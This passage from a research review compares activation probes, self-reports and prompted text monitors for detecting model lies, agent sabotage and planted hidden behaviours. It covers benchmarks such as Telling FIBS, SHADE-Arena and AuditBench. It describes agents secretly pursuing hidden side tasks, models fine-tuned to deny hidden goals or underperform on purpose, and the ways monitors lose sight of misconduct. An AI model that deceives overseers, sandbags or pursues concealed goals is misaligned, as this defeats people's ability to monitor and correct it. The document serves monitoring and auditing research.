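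Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "yes" would match both figures. The AUROCs, which don't reward constant answers, are more informative:

| Predictor | Llama's success, answers hidden | Qwen's success, answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.732 |
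| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.763 |

The average self-advantage is again about 0.013. It could be noise, since two reported results for the same smaller predictor differ by 0.011. With the answers visible, the same calculation gives −0.017, a slight disadvantage. A model that answers wrongly because of a false belief probably still has that belief when it judges the answer.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single Qwen3 8B predictor on the records of eight models. Its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors trained on one target each. It had eight times as many labels, although they covered the same questions. It scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, while a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record scored 0.853. Labels about other models' mistakes can therefore replace labels about the target's mistakes.

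Results differ for other kinds of behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), models trained on examples of their own behaviour predicted that behaviour more accurately than other models trained on the same examples. The researchers trained each model in a pair to predict the other, so a simple difference in ability is unlikely to explain the result.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a target model's behaviour, using 23,944 examples about each target. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Earlier work had found a self-advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues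 suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a varied task takes more data because a model must learn the target's general habits before any private information helps.

### Testing only where the models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary test sets can mask private information. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would answer questions correctly. The probes used activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). For each target model, they compared the probe on its own activations with the best probe on another model's activations, averaging AUROC over layers so that no single layer could determine the result.

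On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe led by about 0.02 on the factual datasets, but Gemma's activations were usually the best for predicting the other models too, so its lead may just come from representing the text better.

On many of the questions, the models either all succeeded or all failed. On average, a pair of models had the same outcome on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose two models have the same outcome on 80% of questions and each is right on half of them. A probe that detects only whether the outside model will succeed then predicts the target's success with an AUROC of 0.80, so it can match a good self-probe without any information specific to the target.

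Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these, the self-probes did better in all nine combinations of target and factual dataset, by about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The advantage on factual questions appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues infer that factual success depends on what a particular model can recall, whereas any model can detect the difficulty of a maths problem from its text.

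The 5% is a share of the distance between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score, so the gaps in AUROC are smaller. In a version of the experiment that added Qwen3 32B as another outside model, the gaps were 0.015 to 0.034 for the original three targets, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. The reported gaps and percentages imply that the self-probes scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, barely better than guessing, and the best outside probes about 0.48 to 0.56.

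### Does the disagreement subset favour the self-probe?

Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions and used the disagreement subset only for testing. If they had trained on the subset, a probe on the outside model's activations could have learned to predict that model's success and reverse the answer, because the target fails on every question in the subset where the outside model succeeds.

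Training on all the questions causes the opposite problem. An outside probe learns that the two models usually succeed on the same questions, but the subset contains only exceptions to that pattern. A small invented example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, independently of each other, so they agree on 82%. The target's activations contain a clue about difficulty that is right 80% of the time. The outside model's activations contain the same clue and also reveal whether the outside model will succeed. The target therefore has no private information at all. With the best possible probes, the AUROCs for predicting the target's success are:

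| Probe | All questions | Disagreements only | Disagreements, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-probe | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.86 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The cross-model probe uses the outside model's success as a sign that the question is easy, which helps on the full set. On the disagreements, this sign is always wrong, so the probe ranks every pair backwards. The self-probe scores 0.50 higher even though the activations it uses contain nothing that the other model's lack.

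So selecting the disagreements can create an advantage for the self-probe. The effect would be smaller with real activations, which would reveal much less about a model's own success, but the measured gaps are only 0.015 to 0.034, so a small effect could explain them. This effect would also produce self-probe scores near 0.50 and slightly lower scores for outside probes.

Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that disagreements are just harder questions. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes' performance fell more. This is a reasonable answer, but selection bias would also produce that difference.

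The experiment still makes it likely that at least some of the models carry information about their own factual recall that the others lack. If all three models' activations carried the same information about each question, a self-probe and an outside probe would make the same predictions, and selecting the questions where they disagree could not separate them. But the gaps don't show that every target has such private information, or how much it would help a monitor.

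Conditional probing on all the questions, with the outside model's activations as the baseline, would avoid the problem. In the example, adding the target's activations would correctly give no improvement. The full test set also matters more than the disagreements to someone deciding whether to pay for access to activations, because nobody knows in advance which model will answer a new question correctly.

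### Whose knowledge is in a description of activations?

Some tools, including ones used in audits, have a second language model describe the target's activations. The second model has its own knowledge, so a correct description may contain no information from the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target into the describing model while it processes a prompt. LIT fine-tunes the describing model to answer questions about activations.

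Li and colleagues first used factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also answered 64% correctly when given the original text instead of activations. These questions therefore can't show whether a tool reveals anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues next trained the target, but not the describer, on biographies of invented people, including their favourite foods, sports and other attributes. When they asked the describer about these people, both methods scored zero on all six attributes. The activations may still have contained the facts without either method extracting them.

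Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, training the describer, but not the target, on facts about the invented people. The describer's answers matched those facts 12% to 45% of the time with LIT and 24% to 50% of the time with Patchscopes. Some answers probably matched by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got several attempts per question. The rest must have come from the describer, because the target was never trained on the facts.

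Li and colleagues suggest that future tests use inputs that the two models answer differently. If the describer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, the activations have probably conveyed something about the target. This test also relies on disagreements, but it compares the same describer with and without the activations, so it doesn't penalise an outside probe for what the probe learned from cases where the models agree.

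## Published comparisons in lie and sabotage detection

Several prominent studies have compared probes with text monitors at detecting lies and sabotage, with conflicting results. Most gave the probe labelled examples and the text monitor only a prompt. The two methods also often differed in how much text they could use, how much tuning they received and the size of the model that read the text.

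The table lists these resources for four comparisons. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research compared their deception probe with a prompted GPT-4o in 2025. Cooney and colleagues compared probes with a language-model judge in June 2026. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered both the black-box and white-box tracks of Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition. *Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, tested probes and text monitors on sabotage by AI agents.

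| Detector | Training labels | Selection labels | Text available | Model that reads the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: probe | Instruction pairs | More iteration | Conversation | Llama 3.3 70B | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Goldowsky-Dill: monitor | None | Less iteration | Conversation | GPT-4o | Similar to the probe |
| Cooney: two probes | Instruction pairs or generated lies | About 3,000 examples | Reply, or answer to a follow-up question | The model under test | Balanced accuracy 0.52 and 0.65 |
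| Cooney: judge | None | None | Conversation and written reasoning | GPT-5.5 Pro | Balanced accuracy 0.82 |
| EleutherAI: white-box entry | Development data, for one probe | Development data and leaderboard | Conversation | 9B judge and the model under test (27B–120B) | AUROC 0.945 |
| EleutherAI: black-box entry | None | Development data and leaderboard | Conversation | 9B judge | AUROC 0.926 |
| *Telling FIBS*: probes | 152,980 transcripts | 5,000 transcripts, plus a choice of follow-up question | Transcript and system prompt | The agent itself | AUROC 0.987 |
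| *Telling FIBS*: monitors | None | One fixed prompt | Transcript | Prompted models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters | AUROC 0.977 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. None of the text detectors had training labels, so these comparisons don't directly measure the gain from using a model's internals.

### Apollo's probe and GPT-4o

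Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their main probe on Llama 3.3 70B with the instruction pairs described earlier, in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe performed about as well as GPT-4o, but the researchers noted that they had iterated more on the probe. If W(n) and B(0) are about equal, any gain from giving GPT-4o labels or more tuning would have put it ahead.

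Instruction pairs are of little use to a text classifier, though, so B(n) with these labels might have been no higher than B(0). Even if the probe and GPT-4o performed equally well, the probe would have the advantage of being far cheaper to run.

The probe's performance varies greatly between versions. Von Klinski and colleagues compared probes built from three of the Apollo group's training recipes. One recipe uses the instruction pairs and another uses role-play. The third asks the model "Are you being deceptive?" and contrasts its activations on the answers "Yes" and "No". On one test, the role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.941 and the single-question probe 0.196. On another, the role-play probe scored 0.393 and the single-question probe 0.956. The single-question probe's sign is the opposite of the expected one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose that sign based on their empirical results,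 which is a small use of selection labels.

In 2025, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed measuring how much a text monitor improves when given a probe's scores. They called this improvement the black-to-white performance boost, and found weak but encouraging boosts from existing deception probes.

This design keeps the monitor and its text the same. Like conditional probing, it measures what the probe adds to a monitor a developer already has. But the probe's scores also carry information from its training labels, which the unaided monitor lacks. A matched control would give the monitor scores from a text classifier trained on the same labels.

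### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lies, including lies elicited by prompts and lies instilled by fine-tuning. Activation probes and a grey-box classifier both performed close to chance in many of its settings.

Results from *Beyond Liars' Bench* suggest that how well a probe detects lies depends largely on the choice of training labels. The paper tested six kinds of probe, all trained on other data, on four of the benchmark's datasets, using Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Their average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48. A probe trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93.

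The follow-up probe, one of the six, is especially comparable to that last probe because both are logistic regressions on the activations at the end of the same follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with its answer filled in. The follow-up probe averaged 0.41, so training on labels from the test distribution raised the average by about 0.52, far more than any AUROC gap between probes and text monitors in the table.

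Some of those labels would probably help a text classifier just as much. In one dataset, the model faces a harmful request and says whether it knows how to perform a hazardous task. A reply counts as a lie if the model denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. A text classifier could score well by recognising denials. The ordinary logistic probe scored 0.13 or 0.14 on this dataset, depending on the layer, so reversing its sign would have given at least 0.86.

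Errors in the benchmark's labels also complicate the comparison. Another of its datasets assumes that a model is lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly in a harmful one. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model review the answers marked as correct, it disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. A judge that knows the right answer would be marked wrong for some correct verdicts, while a probe or text classifier trained on the dataset could learn to reproduce the errors.

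### A judge that reads written reasoning

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on two kinds of lies. In one test, they prompted 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia. In the other, they fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide a particular behaviour, such as assuming the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
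| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first two columns of numbers give median balanced accuracies on prompted lies from the same Qwen models. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question of whether it lied. The unrelated-questions classifier is a grey-box method that asks the model 50 questions unrelated to the lie and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as features.

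GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged the same conversations with only a prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But it could read the models' written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues had trained the models to reason openly about the behaviour they were hiding, and had discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no sign of the hidden belief. As they acknowledge, the text the judge read therefore revealed almost every lie in the test set.

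The results on individual models show how much the judge relied on this reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models do not write out separate reasoning before they answer. On their prompted lies, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.52 to 0.60, while Apollo's probe reached 0.74 to 0.84. On all but one of the other models, the judge reached at least 0.85.

The threshold may partly explain why the judge failed on those four models. The judge counted a reply as a lie only if it gave a confidence rating of at least 8 out of 10, and Cooney and colleagues set this threshold without using labels. GPT-5.5 Pro could probably have answered most of the trivia questions correctly, but a wrong answer without visible reasoning could be a mistake rather than a lie.

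Thresholds also distort the comparison between the two probes. On the trained lies, the Did-You-Lie probe leads by 0.13 in balanced accuracy, but both probes have an AUROC of 0.75. The researchers set both thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, and the threshold for Apollo's probe was evidently too high for these conversations.

Fine-tuning itself seems to have weakened the Did-You-Lie probe. When a system prompt gave an ordinary Qwen model the same secret about the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. Apollo's probe was at chance on those conversations, so it did poorly on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

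A side experiment in the same paper compares activations and output probabilities using the same labels. Cooney and colleagues kept the 50 unrelated questions and the training examples, but replaced the "yes" and "no" probabilities with activations from one layer. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76, though the activations gave the classifier far more inputs to overfit, and another layer might have worked better.

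### Aletheia's Quest

The rules of Aletheia's Quest removed several of these differences. In the black-box track, teams could read each conversation, question the suspect model and use Qwen 3.5 9B as a trusted judge. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The organisers supplied labelled development data.

EleutherAI's black-box entry used the 9B judge in four steps:

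1. Hide the suspect model's final reply and have the judge answer the user's question itself.
2. Have the judge rewrite the suspect's reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without tone or padding.
3. Ask the judge whether the reply is honest or deceptive, and tell it that a single false claim is enough to make a reply deceptive.
4. Ask again with the two options in the opposite order, to cancel any preference for one position.

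The white-box entry kept this procedure and added two signals. For the first, EleutherAI showed the suspect model its own conversation as if another model had produced it and asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The signal was the relative probability of "no" and "yes", and EleutherAI gave it the same weight as the judge's score. The second signal was a linear probe, used only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

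The white-box entry's AUROC was 0.945 and the black-box entry's was 0.926. Because the probe was active in so few cases, this lead of 0.019 is weak evidence about the value of activations. Most of the added signal came from output probabilities, which makes it grey-box. That signal also came from a model three to thirteen times the size of the judge, so part of the lead may come from having a larger model read the conversation.

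The lead also varied across combinations of model and dataset. The competition tested three suspect models on two datasets, Iris and Notus. About half of the total improvement came from Qwen on Notus, where AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.932. For Nemotron on Notus, AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.905. EleutherAI found that having a model judge its own conversations was highly effective for Qwen but not for the other two families.

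Using the judge better improved scores much more than access to the suspect did. The organisers' text judge averaged 0.758, and EleutherAI's four-step procedure added 0.168 to that, nearly nine times the difference between its two entries. Almost all of the gain came on Notus, where the average rose from 0.556 to 0.885. EleutherAI tried around 290 detector modules and could check its progress on the leaderboard, so its score is heavily tuned. An untuned prompt would have made black-box methods look close to useless on Notus.

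The organisers also supplied three probes, whose average scores ranged from 0.565 to 0.644, below the supplied judge's average. But one of them scored 0.989 for Qwen on Iris, where the judge scored 0.964. Researchers who tested only that model and dataset would have reported that the probe beat the judge. The same kind of probe scored 0.479 for Nemotron on Iris.

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, scoring about 0.97 with its white-box entry and 0.95 with its black-box entry. Its method combined a fine-tuned language model with extensive prompting. The difference between the tracks was again about 0.02. All of these are validation scores, and the organisers planned to rank the teams on a hidden test set.

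### Probes trained on 153,000 labelled transcripts

*Telling FIBS* makes the strongest published case for probes as monitors of AI agents. Its dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a "Yes" or "No" answer that the earlier text shows to be true or false. The researchers trained probes on 152,980 of the transcripts.

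They tested the probes in two collections of simulated workplaces, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. An agent carries out a routine task for a user, and in some runs its system prompt also tells it to pursue a second task in secret. Every step from the start of the hidden task onwards counts as positive, and all other steps, including every step of an honest run, count as negative.

After each step, the researchers added a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and filled in the answer. The detector's score is the difference between the probe's outputs for "No" and "Yes". The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

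All the text monitors were prompted language models, and none was trained on FIBS. The published lead is therefore W(152,980) − B(0), and it is about as large as the gain from adding labels. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen agent, training the probes on the full set instead of about 39,000 transcripts raised their AUROC on SHADE-Arena by 0.003 to 0.010. Their lead over the best monitor there was 0.010.

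FIBS consists of text with contextual labels, so one could train a text classifier on it as easily as a probe. That classifier might not have outperformed a prompted monitor, since Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuned lie detectors generalised poorly to new kinds of lies. The researchers have released FIBS, so others can run the missing comparison.

#### Hidden instructions in the system prompt

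The probes also had access to more text than the text monitors. The researchers recorded the activations with the agent's system prompt in the model's context, including its instructions to pursue the hidden task. The text monitors received the user's request and the agent's visible actions, but not the system prompt. A probe that reads only the last few tokens can still pick up information from the system prompt, because attention carries it forward.

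SHADE-Arena normally reminds the agent of its hidden task at every turn. The researchers removed these reminders, partly because leaving them in the transcript would have made detection "nearly trivial". But the same instruction remained in the system prompt, which only the probes could use.

For Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, a detector could reach an AUROC of about 0.83 by recognising only whether the system prompt contains a hidden task. It would score every positive step above every step of an honest run, but would not distinguish positive steps from the earlier steps of the same runs. The negative cases comprise 11,021 steps from honest runs and 5,875 earlier steps, so the AUROC would be (11,021 + 5,875/2) / 16,896.

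The same detector would catch only about 3% of the positive steps at a 1% false positive rate, while the best probe caught 73%. So the probe must have detected more than the presence of the instruction. It may still have benefited from comparing each action with the instruction, which no text monitor could do. An agent that developed a harmful goal during training would have no such instruction in its context.

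The text available to the probe and the monitors differed in other ways. For Kimi K3, the largest agent, the probe's context included the agent's earlier reasoning, which the monitors never saw. But some agents named the hidden task in their visible messages, which helps a text monitor. With Qwen3.5-397B, a search of the BashArena runs found phrases such as "side task" in 125 to 423 of the 628 runs per kind of hidden task, compared with only 8 to 24 with Kimi K3.

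On the steps that Claude Haiku 5.5 monitored, the probe outperformed it by 0.004 for Qwen and 0.024 for Kimi K3. The larger gap for Kimi K3 could arise because the probe is more useful for agents that reveal less, or equally well because the probe's context for Kimi K3 included extra reasoning.

#### Follow-up questions and thresholds

The researchers tried three follow-up questions. On BashArena, they used "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" because less specific questions gave false positives in its long runs. For Qwen3.5-397B, this question raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 over the question used on SHADE-Arena. Without that gain, the probe would probably have trailed the text monitor. On SHADE-Arena, the researchers used a less specific question even though the BashArena question usually scored slightly higher there, so the choice did not favour the probes.

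Each detector's threshold was set on the test data so that it flagged at most 1% of the negative steps. With nearly 17,000 negative steps for Qwen, this barely overstates how well the detectors would do on new runs in the same environments, and both kinds of detector had the same advantage. But the rule penalises detectors that give coarse scores. The text monitors rated suspicion from 0 to 100, and GPT-6.1 Sol often gave the maximum. If more than 1% of negative steps score 100, no threshold satisfies the rule, and the monitor's recall counts as zero.

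When GPT-6.1 Sol monitored Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, its recall was zero at the 1% false positive limit, but it caught 60.3% of the positive steps at a false positive rate of 1.1%. The best probe caught 73.0% at 1%, so its real lead was about 13 points instead of the 73 measured at the limit. Averaging several ratings of each step would probably have broken many of the ties that caused the zero recall.

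#### Blocked requests

Safety filters affected the strongest text monitors even more. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no score for 3,434 of the 21,720 steps by Qwen3.5-397B, because Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, mostly under its policy on cyberattacks. The filter blocked about half of the positive steps and 5% of the negative ones.

The researchers gave blocked requests the highest possible suspicion score. This favors Opus more than treating blocked steps as safe, which would have put its AUROC at or below chance. But about 5% of the negative steps then had the maximum score, so Opus could not flag any step without exceeding a false-positive limit of 1% or 2%. Its zero recall at those limits is therefore a result of the filter, not a measure of how well Opus can judge a transcript. A developer with unfiltered access to such a model might have a much stronger text monitor than any in the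 study, but an outside auditor would face the same blocks.

Blocking does not explain all of the probes' advantage. Kimi K3 blocked none of the SHADE-Arena steps it scored, and when it monitored Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe still caught 25 to 28 percentage points more positive steps. The table compares one of the probes with the best monitor for each agent on the same BashArena steps, at a 1% false positive rate:

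| Agent | Probe recall | Best monitor recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.73 | 0.42 (itself) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.66 | 0.51 (Claude Haiku 5.5) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.92 | 0.76 (itself) |

These gaps are large enough to matter in practice, unlike the differences in AUROC. Even the largest probe in the study has fewer than 13 million parameters, so it takes far less compute to run than a language-model monitor. The experiments don't show how much of the advantage comes from the activations, how much from the labels and how much from the hidden instructions.

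### Hidden goals and the model's own report

*Telling FIBS* also tested introspective lies, which a reader cannot identify from the transcript without knowing something about the model. Eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, each had a hidden goal from fine-tuning and denied having it. The probes had to separate each model's denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it did not have.

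As a baseline, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. This self-report requires no labels or activations.

| Model's hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters researchers at one company | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
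| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes a cloud provider to business customers | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The medians were 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for self-report, and each method scored higher on four of the eight models. At a 2% false positive rate, median recall was 0.40 for the probe and 0.39 for self-report. So 153,000 labels and access to activations gave no overall advantage over asking the model and reading two probabilities.

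An auditor who sees only text could try to estimate those probabilities by asking the same question many times. This would work poorly if the model almost always claimed to be truthful, because a few dozen samples are too few to distinguish a 1% chance of admitting the lie from a 0.1% chance.

The activations contain more information than this probe extracted. The researchers also tried an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Its median AUROC was 0.94, and it clearly beat the probe on three of the eight models and lost on one. The oracle read all 64 layers, while the probe read six, and it takes far more compute to run.

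The last model in the table is a useful control because its goal applies only when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. For business customers, the probe separated the model's false denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. For other users, the same denials are true, and the AUROC fell to 0.745. The probe was therefore responding to more than the wording of the denial, but it may have been responding partly to the line that identifies the customer, which was also in the model's context.

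*Telling FIBS* also compared its probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven models from Cooney and colleagues, this time with the models' reasoning left in the context. Its probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Using more layers and tokens accounted for at least 0.09 of this difference. The rest could come from the training data, the test questions or other differences that the researchers did not separate.

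### When a text judge can guess what the model believes

A text judge can detect some introspective lies because language models tend to be able to answer the same questions. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B gave the identical reply that it did not know the answer to a trivia question. In half of them, the reply was a lie because Gemma had answered the question correctly all five times it was asked directly, while in the other half it had failed all five times.

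The replies contained nothing that could separate the two groups, yet three judges had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question did better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges seem to have used their own ability to answer the question as a guide to Gemma's. This would not help detect a secret goal that only one model has.

One of the introspective tests in *Telling FIBS* probably has the same weakness. The researchers asked models exam questions and told them which answer the key marked as correct. A reply counted as a lie if the model changed its answer to match a wrong key and then defended the new answer. A judge that can answer the question can often detect that the key is wrong. On this test, both the probe and self-report were close to perfect for Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. The probe was clearly ahead on only three of the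 smaller models.

The probes had a more convincing lead over self-report on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. With a follow-up question, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. Self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models, but it was also nearly perfect on Kimi K3.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled these answers by reading them, so using it as the text monitor would largely reproduce the labels. The researchers were instead considering a situation where every available monitor is censored in the same way as the suspect model. A probe trained on other kinds of lies could then be useful, because it would not depend on finding a monitor that gives the true answer. But the evidence is narrower than the number of replies suggests, because each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 different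 questions.

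## White-box tools in whole-model audits

An audit examines a whole model instead of a single text. The auditor investigates a model that may have a hidden behaviour and describes what they find. Researchers test auditing tools by planting a behaviour through fine-tuning, hiding it from the auditor, and measuring how much more often the auditor finds it with a tool than without. The auditor is now often a language-model agent, because a person who has learned the answer can't repeat the test.

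As with introspective labels, activations can add information that the auditor's transcripts lack, because the hidden behaviour is in the model's weights. But a black-box auditor can always ask another question, so a white-box tool's findings have to be compared with everything further questions would reveal.

### Supervision without labelled examples

An auditor rarely has labelled examples of the hidden behaviour, but information about it can enter an audit in other ways.

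The auditor may already know what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested audits of models trained to secretly serve one party's interests, giving the auditor more information at each level. The black-box techniques found nothing at the first three levels and worked only when the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to. If a white-box tool's designer knew what kind of behaviour to expect, the prompt for the text method it is compared with should include the same hint.

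The auditor may also be able to search the model's training data for whatever taught the behaviour, or may have a clean comparison model, such as the original from before fine-tuning. Subtracting the clean model's activations from the suspect model's removes much of what the two share. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) translated such differences into words and recovered the secret word that most of its test models had been trained to conceal. On a second task, detecting broad misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning, the method beat a black-box baseline but not the best existing methods for comparing two models. A text method can also use the clean model, by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their replies.

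Finally, researchers may have developed a tool on models with planted behaviours similar to those in the test.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of auditing tools. It uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The team planted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

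The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
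| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its reply to start with chosen words. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent receives all the results.

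Two of the five white-box tools were kinds of steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations while it replies. The other three were an activation oracle; the logit lens, which turns middle-layer activations into token predictions; and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features. On models trained with synthetic documents and the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Extra tools can hurt by giving the agent false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

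These results are only weak evidence against using activations. Without scaffolding, the three black-box techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so scaffolding added about 17 to 23 points. The activation oracle, logit lens and sparse autoencoders had no equivalent scaffolding. They returned results for the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent could not choose others. A tool that read activations on 100 prompts tailored to the agent's current suspicion might have done much better.

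One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, shows both effects. On one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with the activation oracle. It found the behaviour in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

A lack of tuning is a less likely explanation, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools, including the steering strengths and feature filters, on 12 of the 56 models and counted those models in the results.

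The ranking of tools also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, whose models had learned the behaviours from documents and could readily produce similar documents. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

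### A tool trained on hundreds of planted behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave their tool far more supervision. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and wrote a description of each behaviour as its label. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The version tested on AuditBench used about 600 models.

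An agent with this adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. AuditBench's own figure for its best black-box tool is 58.0%, so the adapter leads by six points or one point, depending on which paper's figure is used.

The adapter requires access to the weights, but it doesn't read activations. It also had about 600 labelled models, all built on the same Llama model as AuditBench's, while the other tools had at most 12. Researchers could use the same collection to train the model that writes inputs for scaffolded text completion, by rewarding inputs that expose the known behaviours. Until the adapter is compared with a version trained this way, we can't tell whether it has any advantage beyond its labels.

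### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without labels for any behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it in three steps:

1. Make two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads z and outputs a vector ĥ.
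2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise short texts by listing what a language model would use to predict the next words. Fine-tune the verbaliser to write each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
3. Use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions with a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², while training the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

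The fraction of variance explained measures progress. It is one minus the ratio of the NLA's average error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 after the third.

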